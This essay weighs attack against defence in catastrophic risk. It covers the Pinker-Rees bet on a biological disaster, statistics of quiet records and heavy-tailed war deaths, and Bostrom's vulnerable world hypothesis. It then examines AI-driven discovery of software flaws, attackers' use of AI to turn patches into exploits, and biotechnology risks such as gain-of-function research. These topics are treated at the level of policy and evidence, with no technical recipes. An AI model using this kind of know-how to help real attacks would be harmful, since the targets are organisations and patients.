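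The COVID-19 pandemic went well past the bet's threshold. The science writer Matt Ridley (2024), a friend of both men, counts at least half a million confirmed deaths by the end of June 2020 and another 1.4 million by December. But Rees had excluded natural pandemics, so the bet depended on whether the virus had passed to people from an animal or escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, the Chinese city where the outbreak began. In January 2021 most experts favoured an animal origin, which would have made Pinker the winner, but both men thought the question too open and agreed to wait.

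In 2022 they settled on a rule under which, according to Ridley, Rees would win if two public health agencies from a list of 11 said by the end of 2024 that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. Pinker (2024) explains in *Betting men*, a letter to The Spectator, that they took the rule from a forecasting website. That website's question, Metaculus' *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), resolved "No", so Pinker won on the agreed terms.

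Under the rule, the bet depended on what the listed agencies were willing to say, and the list included China's own agency and an English one that no longer existed. Shortly before the deadline, Pinker told Ridley that he put the chance of a laboratory leak at 0.6, and Rees also thought the odds favoured a leak. Pinker therefore expected to win the bet even though he thought it slightly more likely than not that Rees had been right about the event. In his letter he accepted that winning would not settle the scientific question.

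The origin of COVID-19 is still unresolved. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group concluded that the weight of the available evidence suggested an animal origin, while the head of the WHO said that all hypotheses remained open. In *COVID's origins*, 23 of the group's original members say that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal source. China has not supplied data that the WHO requested, including genetic sequences from early patients.

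American intelligence agencies disagree about the origin of COVID-19. *The Lab-Leak Memos*, a newsletter article by Justin Hart that is sympathetic to the laboratory theory, quotes a January 2025 memo in which the CIA joined the FBI and the Department of Energy in favouring a research-related incident. The CIA and the Department of Energy had low confidence in that judgement, and four other agencies still favoured an animal origin. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory origin as fact. But after officials declassified more records in June 2026, *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress* (Çebi Demir, 2026) reported that the agencies had reached no definitive conclusion.

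Even a clear win for Pinker would have given Rees little reason to change his mind. Suppose Rees had given the disaster a 50 per cent chance and Pinker 5 per cent. A period without a disaster would then be 95 per cent likely on Pinker's view and 50 per cent likely on Rees's, so it would favour Pinker by less than two to one. A disaster would favour Rees by ten to one. Pinker would have to win four independent bets of this kind in a row to outweigh the evidence from a single disaster.

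UnHerd argued in 2021 that proof that COVID-19 came from a laboratory would be a reason to pay more attention to people like Rees than to Pinker. Such proof would strengthen the case for taking accidents seriously, but it would be weak evidence about Rees's loners, since the researchers in Wuhan were professionals at a state institute. The bet also left out the benefits of biotechnology, such as the COVID-19 vaccines that scientists developed within a year.

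### What a quiet past can show

If we leave aside the origin of COVID-19, we can suppose that 25 years have passed without a biological attack or accident above a certain size. If the chance of such an event is the same every year, *p*, and the years are independent, the chance of having none in 25 years is (1 − *p*)²⁵. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 11 per cent, so by the usual 95 per cent standard, 25 years without an event are compatible with any constant yearly chance up to about 11 per cent.

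| Constant yearly chance | Chance of 25 quiet years | Average deaths a year if one event kills 10 million |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 98% | 10,000 |
| 1% | 78% | 100,000 |
| 5% | 28% | 500,000 |
| 11.3% | 5% | 1,130,000 |

The quiet years rule out some high estimates of the annual chance. If the chance were 20 per cent a year, the probability of 25 quiet years would have been only 0.4 per cent. But a quiet period was likely whether the annual chance was 0.1 per cent or 1 per cent, and those two estimates imply a tenfold difference in average harm. The highest annual chance in the permitted range would make at least one event in the next 25 years 95 per cent likely.

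The upper limit falls as the record gets longer, reaching 1 per cent a year after about 300 quiet years. The record for natural causes of human extinction is far longer, and *Exaggerating the risks* reports the philosopher Toby Ord's conclusion that a risk above 0.1 per cent per century does not fit the fossil evidence. The formula gives a similar limit of about 0.15 per cent per century, because *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 2,000 centuries. Ord also takes into account how long similar species have lasted. No such record exists for engineered viruses, and for most of those 2,000 centuries people could not carry a disease across the world in a day.

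The 11 per cent limit also depends on the yearly chance staying constant, which Rees denies. If that chance started at 0.1 per cent and grew by a fifth each year as tools became cheaper, the first 25 years would still have a 62 per cent chance of passing quietly. By the thirtieth year, the yearly chance would be almost 20 per cent, well above the limit. If defences are improving, the limit could instead overstate the future danger. A quiet record can't show whether the chance is rising or falling.

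Engineers often deal with such uncertainty by releasing an early version of a product and fixing its faults. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance, pt. 1* argues that this approach fails for technologies that could be catastrophic, because an early failure may itself be the disaster. Small failures can still give warning, as laboratory leaks have, but only if people report them and the larger failure resembles them.

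### Pinker, Taleb and heavy tails

Pinker's reading of history had drawn a similar objection before the bet. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), he argued that violence had declined over the centuries and emphasised the "long peace", the decades since 1945 without a war between great powers. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who writes about probability, replied that war deaths have a heavy tail. A few enormous wars account for so many of the deaths that an average from ordinary years is almost worthless.

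Suppose, as a simplification, that each year there is a 99 per cent chance that war kills 10,000 people and a 1 per cent chance that it kills 100 million. The average is then about a million deaths a year. Yet someone who watched for 50 years would have a 61 per cent chance of seeing no great war, and in that case would estimate the average at 10,000, about a hundred times too low.

Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied wars over the past 2,000 years with statistical methods for extreme events. Those methods usually assume that losses have no upper limit, but a war cannot kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb therefore converted the casualty figures to a scale without a limit, estimated the tail of the distribution there and converted the results back. They also tested how sensitive their results were to errors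 in the historical reports.

Cirillo and Taleb found no particular trend in the time between the largest wars. An earlier version of their study, whose abstract appears in *No peace in our time?*, estimated that the true average severity of wars was probably at least three times the average in the historical record. In *Additional comments on Cirillo and Taleb(2014)*, Taleb calls the apparent fall in violence after 1945 an optical illusion, because anyone who starts counting just after an enormous war will see a decline.

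Pinker had answered Taleb before the full study came out. According to *Violent warfare is on the wane, right?*, he accepted that a long quiet period could logically precede a catastrophe but said Taleb had no evidence that this was true, or even plausible. Cirillo and Taleb then provided evidence about the tail. In his joint essay with Rees, Pinker agreed that wars and pandemics have thick tails, which make catastrophes unlikely but "not astronomically unlikely".

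The record since 1945 is too short to show reliably whether wars on the scale of the Second World War have become less frequent. If such wars struck at random about twice a century, 81 years without one would have a probability of about 20 per cent. If the rate had halved in 1945, the probability would be about 44 per cent. Cirillo and Taleb are therefore right that the long peace does not prove a decline. But Taleb's book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) goes too far in saying that the risk of violent conflict "has not been decreasing", because failing to detect a trend in so few events is weak evidence that none exists.

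Pinker also argues that causes such as the spread of trade and democracy have reduced war, and this argument does not depend on counting wars. Someone who thinks that defence keeps up with biotechnology needs causal arguments too, because the five deaths from anthrax letters in 2001 provide almost no evidence about the average harm from biological attacks.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that the lack of a catastrophe so far may be mostly luck. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely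 likely, unless they leave the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means a disaster at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population.

*Vulnerable world hypothesis*, an encyclopedia article, lists the three features of that condition. States have limited capacity to prevent crimes, the world has limited capacity to govern itself, and people's motives are diverse enough that at least a few would cause destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom's remedies are therefore much stronger policing and much stronger global governance.

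He describes four types of vulnerability. In type 1, or "easy nukes", a weapon is so destructive and so easy to use that a few malicious people could cause devastation. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from ordinary materials, and notes that nobody knew this was impossible until physicists had done the research. Rees's lone attacker with a virus is an example of this type. A type-2a technology gives powerful states the means and the incentive to cause devastation, for instance by rewarding whoever strikes first, as in the most dangerous of Jervis's four worlds.

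In a type-2b case, a great many people each have a reason to do something slightly harmful, and the combined effect is devastating even if none of them wants a disaster. Emissions would be an example if the climate were far more sensitive to them than it is. A type-0 technology carries a hidden danger, so its discoverers cause devastation by accident. Bostrom's example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the Earth into another form of matter. *Civilizational vulnerabilities* notes that he attributes such an outcome to bad luck rather than to a failure to cooperate.

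These cases show that a disaster is possible, but not how probable it is. Even if nuclear bombs might have been easy to make, we can't infer how many future inventions will be both easy to make and devastating. *The vulnerable world hypothesis*, a forum discussion of the paper, adds that the urn metaphor makes disaster look inevitable if people keep drawing, though Bostrom does not claim that it is. The urn may contain no black balls. Unlike balls in an urn, inventions also affect one another. For example, a good vaccine makes a dangerous virus less destructive.

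A small risk also does not have to add up to near-certain disaster over time, if it falls fast enough. A constant 1 per cent chance of devastation each decade would make devastation almost certain in the very long run, but if the chance started at 1 per cent and halved every decade, the total would never reach 2 per cent. Economists have used growth models to study how such risks add up.

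## Does AI help those who attack computer systems more than those who defend them?

Computer attacks are far more common than biological ones, so researchers can use counts rather than rely on a handful of cases. By November 2026, the counts showed that AI had made software flaws much easier for both attackers and defenders to find. But defenders still depend on people to repair the flaws and install the repairs, and that work has not sped up nearly as much. For now, this delay helps attackers, mainly against organisations that are slow to update their machines.

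### What each side has to do

Defenders have to find a flaw, confirm it is real, report it to whoever maintains the program, wait for a patch and then install it on every machine that runs the program. Different people usually do these steps. For example, a researcher in one country may find a flaw in a program that two volunteers maintain in another, and the program may run inside products whose owners have never heard of it.

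An attacker has to find a flaw, build a working attack and get in. One person can do all of this without anyone's permission, and can sometimes skip the search because a patch shows which part of a program its maintainer changed. That change is a clue to the flaw, which remains on machines without the patch. Security specialists therefore distinguish known flaws, which already have patches, from zero-days, which Google defines as flaws that someone maliciously exploited before a patch was publicly available.

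| Step | What AI has sped up | What still causes delay |
|---|---|---|
| Defender finds a flaw | Models can search thousands of programs | Very little |
| Defender verifies it | Models can supply evidence that the flaw is real | Specialists reproduce the fault and judge how serious it is |
| Defender reports it | Models can help to write the report | Maintainers have to read it and reply |
| Maintainer repairs it | Models can propose a patch | Maintainers check that the patch works and breaks nothing else |
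| Owner installs the patch | Little so far | Owners test it and find a time to interrupt the service |
| Attacker finds a flaw | Models can search programs and study patches | Very little for known flaws |
| Attacker builds an attack | Models can draft one quickly | Many of the drafts don't work |
| Attacker gets in | Automated tools can try many targets | The tools are conspicuous, so a watchful defender may catch them |

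### Project Glasswing

The best evidence on the defender's steps comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026. It gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws, so that they could repair their software before similar models became widely available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in roughly a month. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

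Anthropic did not say how many of the partners' 10,000 flaws had been repaired. It gave fuller figures for its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, which publish their code for anyone to read and reuse and often rely on volunteers. The model produced 23,019 candidate flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 (28 per cent). Of those checked, they judged 1,587 (91 per cent) to be real flaws and 1,094 (62 per cent) to be high or critical. The reviewers had checked only candidates that the model rated high or critical, so these rates are weak evidence about the other 16,817.

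Anthropic had reported far fewer flaws to the people who could repair them. A mailing-list post by Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes the totals for all severities on 22 May: Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of patches for 97. It had reported 530 high and critical flaws, and maintainers had patched 75.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most maintainers were still within the 90 days they normally get before the finder of a flaw publishes it, some had probably released patches without announcing them, and many were so overloaded that some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic also said that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, but that average can only include flaws already patched, so it leaves out the slowest repairs.

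The latest count, from Anthropic (2026), is for 2 November:

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 1,752 (high and critical only) | 6,376 (all severities) |
| Confirmed as real, as a share of those reviewed | 1,587 (91%) | 6,009 (94%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |

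The share of reported flaws with patches doubled between the two dates, but the number without a known patch tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Anthropic's total of reports rose by about 21 a day, while its total of patches rose by about three a day. Some of the reported flaws may not need a patch, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without an independent check. The 629 patches may not protect many people yet, because Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainer releases a fix, whether or not anyone has installed it.

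Repairs go much faster when an organisation owns the code. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for business customers, those customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says this was faster than open-source patching largely because the firms were fixing their own programs, whereas open-source repairs usually have to wait for volunteers. This suggests that the delay comes less from writing the repair than from finding someone with the time and authority to approve it.

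### The critics of Glasswing

The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, welcomed the discovery of the flaws but complained that almost nobody had patched them. He found "something fishy" in the data and objected that Anthropic withheld the details and asked people to trust it. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, though he offered no comparison in the post, and Anthropic had cited outside testers who ranked Mythos first. If Schneier is right, attackers can more easily obtain a model that is good enough at finding flaws.

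Anthropic has a reasonable case for secrecy because publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. It has tried to make its claims checkable later by publishing a coded fingerprint of each finding in a public ledger. When it releases the details, anyone can compare them with the fingerprint to see whether Anthropic has altered the finding. But the ledger had only 7,349 entries in November, equal to about a fifth of the number of candidates.

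The most detailed criticism has come from Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), published in September, compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers had given those ratings to only 51.3 per cent. The outside firms had also downgraded many of Claude's ratings in May, so two separate groups of reviewers think Claude overstates the severity of flaws. A triage team that trusted its ratings would spend much of its time on less serious flaws.

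In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity noted that Anthropic's ledger listed only 217 findings as fixed, while its dashboard showed 629 on the same date. In September, he had noticed a similar gap, with 202 in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard. Anthropic's published definitions don't explain the difference. Garrity traced 442 entries in the main public catalogue of flaws to Anthropic, so the ledger is probably incomplete. But even 629 is a small fraction of the flaws Anthropic has reported.

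Garrity also questions how Anthropic can claim that 94 per cent of reviewed findings are real when the ledger lists more than 1,600 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) partly answers this, though it doesn't mention him. The 94 per cent includes flaws that someone had already reported or that the maintainer doesn't intend to fix. It therefore measures how often the model has found a genuine fault, a lower standard than finding a new one worth repairing. Anthropic also said it had stopped counting duplicates of its own findings as separate reports, which is why some of its totals fell between October and November.

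This difference makes work for maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a program that transfers data in a huge number of devices, has assessed some of the reports that his project received from Anthropic. Of 34 reports, 19 did not describe security flaws, six described low-severity flaws and nine were still waiting for a decision, according to VulnCheck. Curl has been checked unusually thoroughly over the years, so other programs may have more serious flaws left to find. Still, a volunteer who has to read about four reports to find one minor flaw may reasonably doubt that the reports help.

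In October, Anthropic said that it remained "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). It then introduced a scanner that maintainers can run on their own projects. Maintainers can choose when to receive reports, but they have to check the findings themselves.

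VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws, and Garrity takes this as a sign that Anthropic overstated the danger. The figure doesn't support that conclusion, because attackers exploit only a tiny share of all flaws, and two in 442 is, if anything, slightly above the usual rate. The number would also be low if defenders found the flaws first and repaired them in time.

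### What attackers have done

Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, studied security flaws disclosed between January 2025 and August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. The rise was steeper among serious flaws at large organisations. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) counted about 1,500 such flaws in June, more than three and a half times the highest monthly figure before Claude Mythos was released.

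Google recorded 141 flaws that attackers exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) puts the monthly average at 18, up from 10.5. Zero-days, which are exploited before a patch exists, rose from eight a month to 11. The remaining flaws, which already had patches, rose from two or three a month to about seven and so account for most of the growth. Google thinks attackers may be using AI to study patches and quickly turn them into attacks.

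A simpler explanation for part of the increase is that attackers had more flaws to choose from. They exploited 0.23 per cent of the flaws disclosed in 2026. The public catalogue gained roughly 48,000 flaws in 2025, so the share was much the same that year. Exploitation seems to have risen at roughly the same rate as disclosure, as one would expect if AI had changed little except the number of flaws people find.

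The figures for the most dangerous flaws are harder to explain this way. In 2025, attackers exploited 28 flaws that Google rated high-risk. In the first eight months of 2026 they exploited 75, about four times as many per month. Zero-days also jumped to 22 in August, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). If that figure is comparable with the monthly average of 11, the other seven months averaged between nine and ten, hardly more than in 2025. August may have been the start of a steeper rise or just a bad month. Google warns that with so few cases, one group's campaign or one supplier's patch schedule can move the monthly total.

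None of these counts measures how much harm the attacks did. Google counts an exploited flaw once, whether it lets a thief into one company or thousands.

Defenders' discoveries can also help attackers. In one case, security researchers' AI system found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust software that companies use to give staff remote access to their machines. One group of attackers exploited the flaw within four days of its publication, and five more groups had done so within a week. Customers who installed the patch at once benefited from the discovery, but those who took two weeks were probably worse off than if nobody had found the flaw.

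The evidence that attackers use AI has become stronger during 2026. In May, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described the first zero-day attack that Google believed someone had developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google says it may have prevented this by finding the attack first. Google bases its belief that AI was used on the style of the code. Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) mentions over-explained comments and an invented severity rating, both common in AI-written programs. These clues suggest that AI was used, but a person who had learnt from AI-written code might leave similar ones.

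In November, Google reported an attacker's system that examined new patches, wrote attacks based on them and launched the attacks without a person approving each step. The server that hosted it also held data stolen from victims. But NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google did not say how many organisations the operator had attacked, or establish that the data was stolen using an attack the system wrote. The system is good evidence that someone has automated the whole sequence, but we can infer little from it about how well the system works.

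AI-written attacks often fail. After the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, released patches for two flaws in October, people posted hundreds of supposed attacks that did not work. The security community still had to spend time checking each one. Google also found that the automated tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave traces that make intruders easier to catch. This helps organisations with staff who watch their networks, though Google expects the tools to become stealthier.

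### Tests and contests

Controlled tests measure what AI systems can do without the delays of waiting for a maintainer or a hospital administrator. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses "cyber ranges", which simulate multi-step attacks. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's ranges. Such a model could reduce the skill an attacker needs, which was the second fraction in Pinker's chain. Completing a simulation does not show how often the model would succeed against an unfamiliar network whose staff were trying to stop it.

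On the defensive side, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest that ended in August 2025. Teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source programs without human help. The organisers had planted most of the flaws so they could score the results. In the final, the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them, or 80 per cent. Published patch rates of 60 to 70 per cent are lower because they also count the planted flaws that no team found. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11.

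The systems in the final were older than Mythos, so an inability to write patches can't be the main reason that only 12 per cent of the flaws Anthropic reported have a patch. The contest removed the other obstacles, because teams did not have to persuade an overworked volunteer to accept a patch and nobody had to install it on a machine that was running a factory.

Only a few experiments have set AI attackers directly against AI defenders. Balassone and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, used 23 contests in which two teams of AI agents each protected one machine while attacking the other team's. The results depended heavily on what counted as a successful defence:

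| Measure of success | Share of attempts |
|---|---:|
| Attackers gained initial access | 28.3% |
| Defenders patched a flaw | 54.3% |
| Defenders patched a flaw and kept the service running | 23.9% |
| Defenders also prevented every intrusion | 15.2% |

When a patch alone counted as a successful defence, defenders succeeded almost twice as often as attackers. Once defenders also had to keep the service running, their advantage disappeared, and the remaining differences from the attackers' rate were not statistically significant. However, two teams in each of 23 contests give only 46 results, so the comparison could easily have missed a real advantage for either side. The stricter measures are closer to what most organisations need, since a hospital, for example, can't defend its records by switching off the system that doctors use to read them.

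### How long the advantage might last

The US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, concluded in June 2026 that AI would favour attackers in the near term but might favour defenders in the long term. Anthropic similarly describes the present as a risky transition in which people find flaws quickly and patch them slowly, but expects AI to make software much safer in the end.

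The main argument that defenders will have the advantage in the long term is that they can search first. A developer can run an AI system over a program before releasing it and repair the flaws it finds, so nobody has to report those flaws or install patches for them later. An attacker with the same tool can then find only the flaws the developer missed. This is the favourable end of the scaling model, where both sides search so thoroughly that few usable flaws remain, and it avoids the incomplete patching that spoiled the result.

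Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is less hopeful. His report *Tipping the Scales* (2025) warns that new AI capabilities could move the balance towards attackers. There are good reasons to think that such a shift could last. Checking new programs for flaws doesn't protect old ones, and factories and hospitals keep equipment for decades. An attacker can let an unreliable AI system run unsupervised because a failed attack does the attacker little harm, while a defender who did the same might accidentally shut down their own payroll system. Attackers can also get in by stealing a password or tricking an employee, which patching software doesn't prevent.

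Organisations that adopt AI also take on new software that may have flaws. Google counted 2,076 flaws in AI-related programs between January 2025 and August 2026, more than 1,500 of them in 2026. Attackers have exploited only a few so far.

The National Academies' near-term judgement is better supported than either long-term forecast. Nearly every figure from 2026 shows that flaws are being found faster than they are repaired. The long-term outcome depends on how quickly organisations replace old systems and how much new code developers check before release, neither of which depends on AI's abilities alone. But the claim that attackers must always gain more from AI looks too strong. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, and most users received those repairs automatically.

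### Organisations that patch late

An average across all defenders would not show which ones are most likely to lose. Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers used to need 30 days to develop an attack from a newly released patch, and that AI cuts this to four. A bank installs patches after five days and a hospital after 60. Before AI, the bank was never exposed to these attacks, and the hospital was exposed for 30 days per patch. With AI, the bank is exposed for one day and the hospital for 56. If the bank then uses AI to test patches faster and installs them within two days, it is safe from these attacks again.

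Better searching for flaws leaves the hospital more exposed, even though the suppliers are doing what security experts want. If they release 30 important patches a year instead of ten, the hospital's yearly exposure rises from 300 days to 1,680, counting each flaw separately. The bank uses the same software, and its exposure remains zero.

In May 2017, years before attackers had modern AI tools, the WannaCry attack exploited a flaw for which Microsoft had released a patch about two months earlier. It disrupted at least a third of the National Health Service (NHS) trusts in England, and NHS England estimated that it led to more than 19,000 cancelled appointments. Britain's National Audit Office called it a relatively unsophisticated attack that the NHS could have prevented with basic precautions.

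Hospitals have understandable reasons for installing patches late. A scanner may depend on an old version of Windows that only its manufacturer can change, and staff can't restart a ward's computers whenever a patch arrives. Small firms often have nobody responsible for noticing patches. Anthropic advises such organisations to adopt protections that don't depend on any one patch arriving in time, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping records that reveal an intruder. These measures cost little compared with the damage they prevent, but organisations still need someone to set them up.

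Small firms can avoid much of the problem by renting software instead of running their own. A company that provides email or accounting over the internet can repair its own servers, and every customer gets the repair at once. Google says that such providers routinely fix AI-discovered flaws without listing them in the public catalogue, so the published figures leave out some of the defenders' fastest repairs. A ten-person firm that rents all its software may be safer than a large hospital that runs its own, but the firm also depends more on a few suppliers, the kind of dependence that worries Rees.

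Maintainers will soon have less time to fix software flaws before they become public, and users will have less time to install patches before the full technical details appear. From January 2027, Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 to fix the serious flaws it reports to them before it makes those flaws public, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026). It will also publish full technical details 30 days after a patch appears, instead of 45. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in other companies' software, will cut its 90-day deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

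Anthropic argues that the old deadlines assumed nobody else was likely to find the same flaw soon, which is no longer true now that many people have capable models. If an attacker is about to find the flaw anyway, a long period of secrecy protects nobody, and a short deadline gives the maintainer a reason to hurry. Anthropic will negotiate longer periods for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update. A hospital that runs ordinary office software will get no such extension and will have two weeks less to install each patch before the full details become public.

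## Does biotechnology protect against pandemics more than it makes them possible?

Biotechnology has protected far more people from natural disease than it has harmed, unless COVID-19 came from a laboratory. But anyone who managed to release a contagious pathogen that had been deliberately made or altered would probably have the advantage over defenders at first. Very few people could do that. Several defences would work against almost any germ that spreads through the air, but governments have so far paid for little of that protection.

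### The case that attack has the advantage

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of evidence written with advice from more than 30 countries and international bodies, say that one study suggests attack currently has the advantage in biology. The study is *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025), by Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND. According to a summary of it, Stephen Turner's *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025), they identified five asymmetries, of which four help attackers and one helps defenders. Each has limits, which the right-hand column adds:

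| Asymmetry | The study's argument | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A pathogen multiplies by itself, while people must develop, test, make and deliver a vaccine. | Isolation, masks and clean air can start before there is a vaccine. |
| Cost | Making a pathogen costs far less than vaccinating billions of people and keeping stockpiles. | Most of that spending also protects against natural disease. |
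| Range of threats | An attacker can choose one of more than 1,500 known human pathogens, and the time and place. | Few of them could cause a pandemic, and some defences work against all of them. |
| Tolerance for failure | An attacker can fail and try again, while one failure of defence could be a catastrophe. | Failed attempts can expose or infect the attackers, and health workers can contain many outbreaks. |
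| Money and knowledge | Defenders have more funds, better laboratories and open science, while attackers must hide. | The defenders' lead could shrink as tools become cheaper. |

The study offers reasoned arguments but no measurements. Counting four asymmetries against one does not settle which side has the advantage, just as counting Lohn's nine arguments on each side does not settle the cyber debate. The last row could outweigh the other four, because an attacker who cannot make a working pathogen, as Aum Shinrikyo could not, gains nothing from how fast it would have spread.

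The cost comparison also counts only the price of materials, but most of the difficulty of a successful attack lies in skill, production and secrecy. And defence can still work after some failures. In 2003 SARS reached more than two dozen countries and infected about 8,000 people, and health workers stopped it without a vaccine by isolating patients and tracing their contacts. They were lucky that people with SARS were most infectious once they were visibly ill. COVID-19 often spread from people who felt well, and the same methods failed in most countries.

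*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes a similar case, adding that many viruses still have no cure. That is true, but a virus can be stopped without one. Vaccination eradicated smallpox, which never had a widely used cure. Both works support the conclusion that if someone with the necessary skill releases a contagious pathogen, stopping it will cost vastly more than releasing it did, but neither shows how likely such a release is.

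### What can happen in 100 days

After COVID-19, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international fund for vaccine research, set a target of having a vaccine ready for use within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. How much this would help depends on how fast the disease spreads before the vaccine is ready.

Suppose there are 1,000 cases when the 100 days begin and nothing slows the disease. If cases double every four days, the total would pass the world's population of about eight billion on roughly day 92. If they double every 20 days, the total would reach 32,000 by day 100. The last column allows a further 100 days for making and delivering doses.

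| Cases double every | Cases after 100 days | Cases after 200 days |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 days | More than the world's population | More than the world's population |
| 7 days | 20 million | More than the world's population |
| 10 days | 1 million | 1 billion |
| 20 days | 32,000 | 1 million |

Real outbreaks slow down because people change their behaviour and fewer people remain who have never had the disease. The early growth still matters most for a vaccine. Against the fastest disease in the table, even a vaccine that met CEPI's target would arrive too late for nearly everyone unless other measures had slowed the spread.

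Measures that slow an outbreak can gain time even if no single one is close to perfect, provided that people keep them up for months. If each infected person infects two others four days later, cases double every four days. Measures that prevent 43 per cent of those infections reduce the average number each person infects to about 1.15, so cases double only about every 20 days. If measures prevent more than half of the infections, the outbreak shrinks.

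### The dispute over gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. A lot of this work is harmless, such as adapting a virus to grow well enough to make a vaccine. The dispute is about a few experiments, such as the influenza work that alarmed Rees, that could make a pathogen spread more easily or kill more people.

Supporters of the influenza experiments argue that if researchers know which changes would let bird flu spread between people, health agencies can look for those changes in poultry and prepare vaccines. *The New Bioweapons* (Brent, McKelvey and Matheny, 2024) describes a practice with a similar rationale, in which banks hire experts to break into their computer systems and report the weaknesses. But a laboratory that has made a more contagious virus has to keep it from escaping, while an expert who breaks into a bank's network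 can leave without taking anything. Opponents add that a change that matters in one strain may not matter in another, so the warning may be unreliable, and that scientists can learn much of the same from harmless versions of a virus.

Estimates of the danger differ enormously. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby put the chance that a laboratory doing such work would start a pandemic at between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 per year. Given how many people a pandemic might kill, they calculated an expected toll of between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory per year. Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch experiments, replied that with his laboratory's precautions, a pandemic would be expected less than once in a billion years.

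Lipsitch and Inglesby based their estimate on the record of accidents at other secure laboratories, while Fouchier based his on the safeguards at his own. His laboratory may well have been safer than average, but an estimate as low as his can be right only if every safeguard works as designed and the staff have thought of everything that could go wrong. The smallpox death at Birmingham in 1978 shows how hard that is. If Lipsitch and Inglesby were right, ten laboratories doing this work for ten years would together have a 1 to 10 per cent chance of starting a pandemic. The experiments would need to save a great many lives to justify that, and their benefits are even harder to measure than their risks.

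In 2017 the US government lifted its 2014 pause on funding for gain-of-function research and began reviewing proposals case by case. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function work until officials had written a stricter policy. Neither pause bound private laboratories or other countries.

### The warning about mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses only one. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that a mirror bacterium able to survive and reproduce might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the proceedings of a workshop, describes this as a concern for both human health and the environment.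 Treatments might help some patients, but they could hardly protect wild populations of plants and animals.

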